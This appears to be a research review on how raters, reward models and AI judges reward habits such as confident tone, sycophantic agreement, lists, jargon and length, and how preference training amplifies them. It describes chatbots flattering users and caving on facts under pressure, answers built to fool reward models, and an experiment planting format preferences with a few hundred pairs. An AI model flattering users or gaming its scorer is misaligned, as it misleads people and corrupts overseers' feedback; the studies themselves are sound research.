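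Rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since people may call an answer assertive because it is good. The cautious instruction also changed the content, raising the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, and people dislike refusals whatever their tone.

Their evidence on factual errors is more convincing. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, left out the refusals, and compared their findings with the paid raters'. The raters missed errors overall, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. The cautious answers actually contained fewer, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

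A confident tone can win comparisons even among raters who care only about accuracy, because the tone changes what they believe is accurate. Telling raters to put accuracy first wouldn't fix this, because they would still need the time and knowledge to check the answers.

### Agreement against criticism

Experiments on flattery are larger and more recent. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked people to imagine themselves in one of four personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where readers decide who was at fault, and in each case they had blamed the poster. Participants read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum's readers.

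In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain how they matched the replies. GPT-4o had originally told the person they were not in the wrong. The researchers then had it write the opposite verdict in the same style, using the human reply's arguments. They also made a warmer, chattier version of each reply to vary friendliness separately from agreement.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to either defend or condemn what they had done. Across the experiments, people rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The friendlier wording had no significant effect on rated quality.

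The preference was at least as large among people who only imagined the conflict as among those discussing their own. This is relevant to John Schulman's question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Having someone else judge may not remove the bias towards agreement, at least if that person tries to see things from the writer's side.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so their result might mainly show that people dislike being told they behaved badly. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people chat briefly with three unlabelled chatbots that had the same instructions on tone and formatting. One affirmed the person's views, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue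 with, 54.6 percent chose the affirming one, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance.

People who chose the affirming chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the affirming chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not significantly higher for practical information. A single overall rating would combine these qualities, so a reward model trained on it could not separate comfort from good advice.

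### More flattery than usual

Ordinary assistants already agree with people a good deal, so it matters whether people want even more agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were moderately and extremely sycophantic.

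People rated the accuracy-first version lower than all the others for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people objected to the disagreement or to the way the chatbot expressed it, because their instructions changed both.

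It is striking that extra sycophancy brought no gain, given how differently the versions behaved. In an automated test where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the ordinary version ended up right 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.7 percent for the extreme version. But the people in the study were discussing matters of opinion, so they had little chance to notice the extreme version giving in on a fact.

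Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people liked a chatbot slightly less when it was told to be more sycophantic. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, often after talking to a chatbot. With ordinary instructions, 62 percent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported what the person was already inclined to do, and this rose to 77 percent when it was told to be more sycophantic. Across about 10,000 conversations, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale.

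Those differences are tiny, but with so many conversations, a real preference for more flattery should have shown up. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter about as much as people like. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments.

These results fit with the studies that found a preference for agreement, provided that people mark an assistant down for agreeing less than they are used to but don't reward it for agreeing more. Preference data would then push a blunt model towards agreement and have much less effect on one that was already agreeable. The studies also used different tasks, which may matter as much. Someone describing a quarrel with a sister may want support, while someone choosing investments mostly wants to choose well.

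### Whether people notice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 beginners in machine learning fix faulty code with the help of two chatbots. One confirmed the beginners' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. The researchers designed the two to behave alike when a question contained no mistake, and the participants spent about 15 minutes with each.

People did worse with the agreeable chatbot but rated both about equally helpful and reliable. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the two had differed, 12 of the 24 participants had noticed nothing, and another five mentioned unrelated things such as formatting. Some blamed themselves, saying they must have asked poor questions. The study is small, and 15 minutes is a short time to judge a chatbot. Still, it suggests that people can fail to notice a chatbot agreeing with them when it doesn't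 also gush with praise, particularly if they don't know the right answer.

People can also mistake agreement for impartiality. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

People who have used a chatbot for a while may spot its habit of agreeing more easily than a rater who sees two answers once and has no history with it. When Bo and colleagues asked their 24 participants about chatbots they had used in everyday life, 12 described chatbots contradicting themselves to keep agreeing with the user.

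Experienced users sometimes check for sycophancy themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions in which people compared several assistants or tested one for consistency. Not everyone wanted the flattery gone, and people dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health often sought affirmation on purpose.

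### Whose taste the experiments measure

Paid raters, people trying an assistant once and people who use it every day may want different things. Juzek and Ward note that raters often live in the Global South, while complaints about words like "delve" come mostly from the Global North. Assistants may therefore reflect the raters' English and annoy everyone else. Neither of their experiments included a comparison group of people who complain, so the results can't confirm this explanation. In their 2024 study, they also searched collections of text from different varieties of English and found no variety in which the suspect words were especially common. This counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian raters, although the collections were small, mostly about a million words each.

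Repetition may matter more than geography. A rater who sees "nuanced" in one abstract has no reason to mind it, but someone who reads an assistant's answers all day may be sick of the word within a week. A single comparison of two answers can't measure that annoyance, because neither answer is repetitive by itself. Researchers would have to check whether people's choices change as they read more from the same model. Juzek and Ward's participants each read a series of texts from one model, but neither study reports whether their preferences shifted as they read.

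Some evidence on flattery comes from longer use. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day about matters such as relationships and careers. People with the affirming chatbot felt more understood as the weeks went on, and consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people with the neutral one rated theirs. Three weeks is short compared with how long many people have used ChatGPT, and these participants discussed personal problems rather than tasks such as working on spreadsheets.

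Regular users may at least learn to discount the flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot generally moved people away from their initial inclination, despite its supportive slant, and did so more for those who used AI at least weekly. This result is about how much the chatbot swayed people rather than how much they liked it, so regular users might discount its praise and still enjoy it.

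People can also like something in the moment that isn't good for them. By the end of the three weeks, people who used the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A developer who collected only a rating after each conversation, similar to the thumbs-up data OpenAI used for GPT-4o, would have seen that people found the affirming chatbot more helpful but missed its effect on their social lives.

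## Testing reward models and AI judges with altered answers

Assistants often learn people's preferences through a scorer, either a reward model trained on people's choices or an AI judge standing in for them. To test whether scorers reward habits that people dislike, researchers give the same altered pairs of answers to scorers and to people. In the main study of this kind, reward models favored lists, as people did, but did not mark down jargon, which people disliked. AI judges chose flattering answers far more often than people did.

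### Rewriting an answer twice

The simplest test compares a reward model's average score for answers that have a habit with its average score for answers that don't. Like the counts from preference data, this comparison is misleading if the habit tends to come with something else that affects the score.

Altered pairs avoid this problem only if the rewriting changes nothing else. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how a single rewrite can mislead. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it shouldn't, and added typos to the reviews that did start with one. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing these two scores would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the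 score by two points.

Their method, called RATE, adds a step. GPT-4o rewrites its own version so that it starts with a vowel again, and the result also scores −5.6. Both rewrites now have correct spelling, so the difference between them is zero, as it should be. For an answer y that lacks the habit, the estimated effect is:

effect = s(add(y)) − s(remove(add(y)))

Here s is the reward model's score, and "add" and "remove" are the two rewrites. If the answer already has the habit, the rewriter removes it first and then puts it back. The researchers average the effect over many answers. As they added typos to more of the words, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

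Reber and colleagues prove that the side effects cancel on average under two assumptions. The rewriter must make the same kinds of unwanted change when it adds the habit as when it removes it, and those changes must affect the score equally whether or not the answer has the habit. Spelling corrections probably meet both conditions. Length is harder to test, because a rewriter that lengthens an answer may add facts and one that shortens it may drop some. The longer version could then score higher because it is more informative.

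The result also depends on which answers the researchers alter. Many answers contain lists because the task called for one, so removing those lists could lower the score for good reason. Adding lists to answers written in prose comes closer to testing for a mannerism. Reber and colleagues defined a separate average effect for each case and found that the two can differ substantially.

Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several reward models that ranked highly on a standard test. The simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. They suggest that reward models' well-known bias towards long answers may come mostly from poor measurement.

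### Comparing scorers with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to make pairs for five habits: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They report two figures for each:

skew = share of pairs in which the scorer chooses the version with more of the habit

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the scorer and the majority of people choose differently

A good scorer would have a miscalibration of zero, and its skew would match people's. That skew need not be 50 percent, since people may have good reason to like a list. Neither figure measures the size of the score difference. A reward model that gave every long answer a tiny bonus would have a skew of 100 percent. This is one way a noticeable skew for length could coexist with the small effects that Reber and colleagues found.

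The researchers used 100 questions for each habit. For length, structure and jargon, they took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they mostly used human-written questions about research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote all the answers.

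Four reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored the answers. All four reward models were trained on Skywork's second release of preference data. Three people also judged each pair and could declare a tie. For four habits, they were participants from the online panel Prolific, in the United States and Britain. For vagueness, which required specialist knowledge, they were three of the researchers.

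The table shows how often the reward models and the human majority chose the version with more of the habit.

| Habit | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

### Lists: a shared taste

Structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five, at about 15 percent. People and reward models both chose the structured version about nine times in ten, so the reward models probably learned this preference from raters, who also usually favor lists in preference datasets.

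A reward model could get close to the 15 percent figure by giving every list a bonus, even when the task didn't call for one. Two judges who each picked the structured version 89.5 percent of the time without reading the question would disagree in about 19 percent of pairs. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the reward models favor lists only when people want them.

The paper's appendix repeats the instruction for removing flattery where it should give the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying error. People were evenly divided on flattery, so they would be unlikely to have favoured one version so strongly in the structure comparison if the two had differed only in flattery.

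### Jargon and vagueness: errors by the reward model

Miscalibration was above 50 percent for both jargon and vagueness, but the reward models didn't favour jargon. They chose it slightly less than half the time, but didn't penalise it as much as people did. A scorer that picked the jargon version at random in 47.5 percent of pairs would disagree with people about 49 percent of the time. The reward models did no better than that, so their choices on jargon seem to have had little relation to people's.

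The training data may explain this. In the Skywork pairs, answers with jargon won slightly more often than answers without it, perhaps because raters preferred the more expert answers, which also tended to contain technical terms. In the altered pairs, where the content stays roughly the same, people rejected jargon about four times in five. The reward models could not separate the effect of the terms from that of the expertise, so they may have learned to reward both. It is also possible that the original raters liked jargon more than the Prolific participants did.

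Across the five habits, having more of a habit had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices on the altered pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models can turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences. But the comparison with the training data is not quite fair, because the rewrites exaggerate each habit. One of their examples describes exercise as promoting "hemodynamic homeostasis", which few ordinary answers would do.

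The evidence on vagueness is weaker because the human judges were experts who had designed the test. Ordinary raters, like the reward model, might prefer a broad overview to technical detail they can't check. If so, the model's preference for vague answers would come from raters, and the experts' disagreement with the model would not reveal this.

The rewriter was also instructed to touch on a wider range of topics in the vague version, while the specific version was supposed to explore one of them in depth. In the researchers' printed example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points followed by a sentence that starts with "In summary", while the specific answer is in prose. The reward model that preferred the vague answer may have been responding to the labels, the breadth or the summary.

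### Length: people who barely agree

Reward models chose the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while the majority of the three people chose it in 33.7 percent. The averages clearly differ, but the three people often disagreed with one another on individual pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement among three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. Random votes would score 75 percent on average, or somewhat less if some were ties. The scores were 71.9 percent for length and 74.1 percent for sycophancy, compared with 80.7 percent for structure and 85.7 percent for vagueness. The votes on length look like those of raters who mildly prefer shorter answers but don't agree on which long answers are too long. If each rater had a 39 percent chance of picking the longer version on every question, the majority would pick it about 34 percent of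 the time.

Even an excellent reward model would often disagree with votes this noisy, so a model's miscalibration on length and sycophancy is partly due to how few people judged each pair. The skew is more informative for these two habits because it is an average over 100 pairs, which reduces the effect of random votes.

### Flattery: a taste of AI judges

AI judges chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people were split roughly evenly. The reward models' choices were close to people's, so the Skywork data doesn't seem to have trained them to favor flattery. A developer who replaced human raters with these AI judges could bias the preference data toward flattery.

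Cheng and colleagues found that people rate affirming replies more highly, which seems to conflict with people's indifference here, but those replies differed in their verdict. Bharadwaj and colleagues had the rewriter validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language, without being "over the top", which is closer to the friendly wording that made no significant difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. People may care whether an assistant takes their side but be fairly indifferent to compliments. The Prolific participants were also reading answers to somebody else's opinion.

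The AI judges were instructed only to choose the better of two responses, with no guidance on flattery, length or style. A more detailed rubric might have reduced the bias, and trying one would take much less work than retraining a reward model. All three judges are now well behind the best models, so the figure of 75 to 85 percent may not apply to the judges that developers use today.

### Training reward models against a habit

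Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on counter-examples, pairs in which only the rejected answer has a given habit. They made these by taking pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the habit and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each habit were enough to change the reward models' behaviour, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed almost the same.

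Miscalibration fell by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness, 17.0 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. With 100 pairs per habit, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the changes in length, structure and sycophancy all include zero, so the two increases may be due to chance.

More disagreement with people about structure would still make sense, because the reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and training on the new pairs weakened it. When a reward model's preference already matches people's, counter-examples override the raters instead of correcting an error. A developer might have a good reason to do that, for example if readers tire of lists that raters prefer in single comparisons, but the reward model will then agree less with the people it is supposed to represent.

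The study has no comparison with reward models that received the same amount of ordinary extra training. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) included one in *RewardExplainer*. They too trained reward models on pairs in which the losing answer shows a superficial habit, then tested them on RewardHackBench, a collection of answers designed to fool reward models. One model, RM-Mistral-7B, improved from 70.2 to 78.7 percent with these pairs and to 76.2 percent with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. Most of the gain came from having more data of any kind, and the targeted pairs added about 2.5 points.

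Reber and colleagues also used RATE to examine a reward model from the company NCSOFT that was meant to fix several biases of an earlier one, including its bias towards length. They found that the length bias had improved less than it first appeared, and that the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

Newer reward models do much better on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle differences between answers and on their style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for the test's easy, normal and hard questions. Two of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied score 49.3 and 42.1 percent on the hard questions, where guessing would give 50. The best model in Skywork's newer series, which was trained on 40 million pairs, scores 93.5, but small models in the same series score between 55 and 60 percent. A high score also doesn't rule out a preference for lists,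 because a reward model could get every question right and still prefer the answer with a list when two answers are equally good.

### Looking for habits nobody listed

All of these tests start with a habit that the researchers already suspect. He and colleagues instead trained a language model to read two answers with different scores and propose which behaviour led the reward model to score one higher. They then tested each proposal by rewriting the low-scoring answer to add the behaviour, which should raise its score, and the high-scoring answer to remove it, which should lower its score.

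Each rewrite is compared with the original answer, as in the single-rewrite method that Reber and colleagues criticise. Requiring both changes gives some protection, because if the rewriter tidies every answer, the tidying helps a proposal pass the first test but makes the second harder to pass.

Most of the proposed explanations failed at least one of the two tests. GPT-4o's explanations for one reward model's scores passed both tests 35.6 percent of the time. The best of He and colleagues' own models reached 48.4 percent after training on the results of such tests. An explanation of why a reward model scored an answer highly can sound convincing and still be wrong, which is a reason to distrust untested explanations.

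From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the method found that the reward model tended to favour six suspicious features: padding, formal or technical wording, repetition of details the user had supplied, topics beyond the question, more definitive phrasing, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. In the example given for definitive phrasing, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

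The study by He and colleagues didn't include human ratings of the same rewrites, so the six preferences may not all be errors. Hosking and colleagues found that people also give higher ratings to assertive-sounding answers, so RM-Mistral-7B may have learned that preference accurately from its raters.

### Features inside reward models

Researchers can also look inside a reward model to see what contributes to a score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one, called SARM, that makes this easy. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of a Llama 3 model, then attached it halfway through the network and discarded the later layers. The score is a weighted sum:

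score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Each z is the strength of a feature in the answer, and each w is a weight that the model learns from preference pairs. In the smaller version, M is about 49,000, but only 144 features can be active for any answer. Researchers can therefore list everything that contributed to a particular score. This transparency didn't make SARM less accurate. The largest version scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model that also learned from Skywork's data.

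GPT-4o named the features after reading sentences that activate them. Features for calculations, ethical considerations and general advice have positive weights, while those for offensive language and criminal instructions have negative weights. Most of the examples that Zhang and colleagues print concern content rather than style. When they increased the weight of one safety feature, safe answers to risky questions scored higher and other scores hardly changed. A developer could use the same method to reduce a bonus for a habit without collecting new pairs, if a single feature captures the habit.

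An earlier study, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, found cruder biases in a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score. So did telling users that they were right and the assistant was wrong. Removing the related features lowered these scores, which shows that the features helped cause the increases, but usually didn't eliminate the increases entirely.

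The same reward model penalised web addresses so heavily that an irrelevant fact about Paris could score higher than an answer containing one. A reader of the study searched HH-RLHF for the start of a web address and found it only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the chosen answer in 199. This is a simple example of tracing a reward model's bias to its data, although the counts don't show why raters rejected those answers. The addresses may have been fake. In the same discussion, a commenter guessed that this reward model was just weak and doubted that ChatGPT's would have the same faults.

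### Features that preference training amplifies

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied the assistant instead of the scorer. They froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and used preference pairs and a method related to DPO to train a small add-on that can strengthen or weaken the features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer. Because the add-on can act only through features that have descriptions, researchers can see what preference training changes. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset built on AI feedback, with ratings from a reward model, so any preference the add-on learned came from AI scorers and not directly from human raters.

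A language model sorted the features into groups, including style (formatting and punctuation) and alignment (concepts such as honesty and safety). In the 9-billion-parameter model, the share of active features related to style rose by 256 percent, while the share related to alignment fell by 54 percent. The researchers then switched off the add-on's effect on each group in turn and measured the training loss, which is higher when the model is worse at separating chosen from rejected answers. In the smaller model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style features, but only to 2.63 without the alignment features. The pattern was weaker in the larger model, where the loss rose to 3.21 and 2.67, respectively.

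Style features therefore accounted for much of the separation between chosen and rejected answers. In the smaller model, one of the ten features that the add-on strengthened most responds to dashes, including em dashes, which many readers regard as a sign of AI writing.

The altered models hardly worked, so the experiment doesn't establish that preference training causes em dashes. In comparisons with a reference model's answers, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 76 percent to zero. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the add-on pushed style features to extremes because nothing in the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. The dash feature also appears in a list with features for code comments, legal terms and mathematical notation. Nobody checked whether the model wrote more dashes. The experiment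 shows that style was a useful signal in these preference pairs, but it doesn't show which habits an assistant would acquire from ordinary training on them.

### Closing summaries and closing offers

Many assistants end an answer by repeating its main points or offering further help, as in "Let me know if you'd like a shopping list." These habits are among the most familiar, but a search found no direct test of whether reward models or AI judges favor them, only suggestive evidence.

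SparseRM is a small reward model built from a sparse autoencoder's features. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) list "Concluding or summarizing statements" among the top features for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They don't say whether the feature is more common in preferred or rejected answers. Their sample answers for this test are single sentences, such as one giving the life expectancy in the United States, which leaves nothing to summarise. Nearby features in the list concern disagreement, joking and untrue remarks. Liu and colleagues interpret the group as a sign that the model is judging whether statements are correct.

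SARM provides better hints. Its feature for ethical considerations responds to several sentences, including an offer to answer other questions, and its feature for guidance and support responds to a similar offer. Its feature for general advice responds to a sentence that starts with "Ultimately", sums up a comparison of two books and ends with "Happy reading!" All three features have positive weights.

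But a feature can respond to an offer for some other reason. The other examples for the ethical considerations feature include a warning about sensitive information and a polite attempt to change the subject. Assistants often end refusals with an offer of other help, so the feature may reward the refusal and still be active when the offer appears. SARM also scores the whole answer from its final token, so closing sentences could show up among the examples just because they come right before that token.

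The example of padding that He and colleagues give also resembles a closing summary. It follows a one-sentence answer about a model's accuracy with a second sentence that starts with "In other words" and repeats the first. However, their category covers padding anywhere in an answer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of padding at the end.

Closings would be easier to test properly than most habits, because researchers could add or delete the last sentence and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. They should do both, since the answers that already end in a summary may be the ones where it is useful. The sample should include short answers as well as long ones, because a summary may help the reader after two thousand words but is just a habit after two lines.

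The main difficulty is that a closing sentence makes an answer longer. Each answer would therefore need a third version with an equally long sentence elsewhere, perhaps a harmless extra detail in the middle. If the version with the closing sentence scored no higher than this one, the scorer would be rewarding length. A fourth version could put the summary at the start, to show whether the scorer rewards summaries in general or specifically at the end. Offers and summaries would need separate tests, since an assistant can have one habit without the other.

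People would have to judge the same versions, in larger numbers than in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Reliably detecting a preference of 55 to 45 takes about 800 judgements on separate pairs. If scorers rated the endings higher and people didn't, the habit would likely come from an error in the scorer. If both rated them higher, it would likely come from raters' taste. If neither did, it probably came from somewhere else, such as SFT examples that already end this way.

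Testing offers would need one more condition, because a rater who sees a single answer can't tell whether the offer leads to anything useful. Some participants could continue the conversation and rate it at the end, after accepting an offer or reading past several.

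## How a small preference grows during training

Raters who choose answers with some habit 55 times in 100 have only a slight preference for it. An assistant trained on their choices can still show the habit in most of its answers, because training pushes the assistant towards whichever answers score higher instead of matching the raters' proportions. The main limit on this push is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

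### From a mild preference to a common habit

Developers who use a reward model usually train the assistant to maximise the model's score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. DPO has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model, and the constant in its scores is the same β.

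Suppose the assistant picks between two versions of an answer that differ only in a habit, and the habit adds Δr to the score. The starting model picks the version with the habit with probability p₀. Training looks for the new probability p that maximises

pΔr − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The first term is the expected bonus and the second is the penalty. At the best value of p, a further small increase would cost as much in penalty as it gains in bonus, so the derivative is zero:

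Δr − β[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] = 0

Since p/(1 − p) is the odds of the habit, this rearranges to

new odds = old odds × exp(Δr/β)

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, derive the same multiplier for any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a habit that wins 55 percent of comparisons has a Δr of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, the odds of the habit appearing grow by a factor of exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A habit that starts in 20 percent of answers has odds of 0.25, which rise to 1.86, so it ends up in about 65 percent of answers. If β is 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the habit ends up in 93 percent. The table starts from 20 percent in every case.

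| Share of comparisons the habit wins | Δr | Final share of answers, β = 0.1 | Final share of answers, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 27% | 36% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 94% | over 99% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 99% | over 99% |

The last row corresponds to the decorated egg answer. Even the 52.4 percent preference for AI-sounding vocabulary, if real, would multiply the odds by about 2.6 at the milder setting.

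If β were 1 and the starting model had the habit half the time, the trained assistant would show it in exactly 55 percent of answers, the same proportion in which raters chose it. Developers use much smaller values because the penalty also limits improvements in accuracy and helpfulness, but lowering β weakens the penalty on compliments and bold type too.

The habit grows faster when developers train in rounds, as some do, because each round starts from the previous round's model and multiplies the odds again. In the ideal case, two rounds with β at 0.1 raise the habit's rate from 20 percent to 65 percent and then to 93 percent, the same final result as one round with β at 0.05.

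Multiplication also means that a habit with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a rare habit can become common if the bonus is large enough. This fits Lambert's view that post-training mostly amplifies what a base model can already do.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Real answers that differ in one habit usually differ in other ways too. Suppose an assistant's more complete answers tend to contain lists. Training will then make lists more common because complete answers score higher, even if the reward model gives no bonus for the list itself. The relevant Δr is therefore the overall reward advantage of the assistant's natural answers that have the habit. Altered pairs, which differ only in the habit, deliberately exclude most of that advantage, so a habit can show little or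 no advantage in those pairs and still spread.

The formula also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' 55 percent exactly, that the bonus is the same for every prompt, and that training continues until it reaches the best balance, though it usually stops earlier. An assistant could learn to use lists for packing advice and prose for condolences, and an average across prompts would conceal this. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a model actually changes, since the formula only indicates the change that the incentives favor.

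### Counting and removing formats

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced bold type and lists from preference pairs to a reward model and then to an assistant. They first counted how often chosen and rejected answers used each format. The table gives these shares for three datasets, taken from the version of the paper published in 2025. People voted on the Chatbot Arena answers, and GPT-4 judged the other two sets.

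| Feature | Chatbot Arena: chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval: chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback: chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 22.5% / 24.0% |
| Openings such as "Sure" | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 10.9% / 11.7% |
| Average length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |

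The researchers conclude that GPT-4 generally favours these features more strongly than people do. The large gap for bold type on AlpacaEval is only weak support for this, because AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with GPT-4's own, so the gap also depends on how the 258 models in the collection differ from GPT-4 in ability and style. The gaps in UltraFeedback are smaller, perhaps because its judge scored qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following separately before the scores were combined.

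Counts can't separate the effects of formats that appear together, such as a numbered list after "Sure". The researchers therefore took 200 answers with each format, removed the format, and had several scorers compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80 percent of pairs and the plain version in 1 percent, and rated the rest as ties. For lists, it rated 53 percent of pairs as ties and almost always chose the list in the others. The test used only answers that already had the format, so some of the lists may have been useful, and no people judged these pairs.

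Results for one reward model, FsfairX, suggest that faint patterns in the data can grow before an assistant is involved. Emojis appeared in 0.49 percent of the chosen answers in its training data and 0.61 percent of the rejected ones. On the altered pairs, FsfairX picked the version with emojis only 15 percent of the time. The small difference in the data may not have caused the large one in the scores, since emojis may go along with other things that raters disliked.

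The reward model that Reber and colleagues examined was NCSOFT's attempt to correct FsfairX. The correction reduced the preference for bold type from 95.5 to 77.5 percent of pairs, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent. NCSOFT's counter-examples were not about formatting, and nobody had checked for lists.

Formatting can also reverse a judgement about content. Given two correct solutions to a problem about the length of a building's shadow, GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous one. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues put parts of the less rigorous solution in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead.

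### Planting a preference

Most evidence on preference data comes from researchers who start with a habit and look for its cause. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also changed the data and measured the effect. They took about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs as a baseline and added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had a particular format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained reward models on the mixed data, then measured how often each model preferred the formatted version in the altered pairs.

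| Training data | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| Baseline + 0.14% planted pairs | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Baseline + 0.35% planted pairs | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| Baseline + 0.70% planted pairs | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each row after the first describes two separate reward models, one with planted bold and one with planted lists. The smallest dose is about 100 pairs and the largest about 500. A very small dose was enough to shift the preference for lists, while most of the change for bold came with the last increase in dose. With only 200 test pairs per format, each figure could easily be off by six or seven points, but that is far too little to explain the rise from 51 to 77.5 percent or from 57.5 to 88.

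These percentages can't go straight into the amplification formula, because, like skew, they don't measure the size of the bonus.

The planted pairs also have an unusually strong effect on the reward model. Their answers differ only in format and the formatted answer always wins, so format is the only feature the model can use to predict the choice. In ordinary data, the answer with a list sometimes loses, and the answers differ in many other ways that could account for the choice. If the one percent were instead ordinary pairs in which the winning answer had a list, the effect would probably be much smaller. The test pairs were also made by the same procedure as the planted ones, which made it easy for the learned preference to carry over to them.

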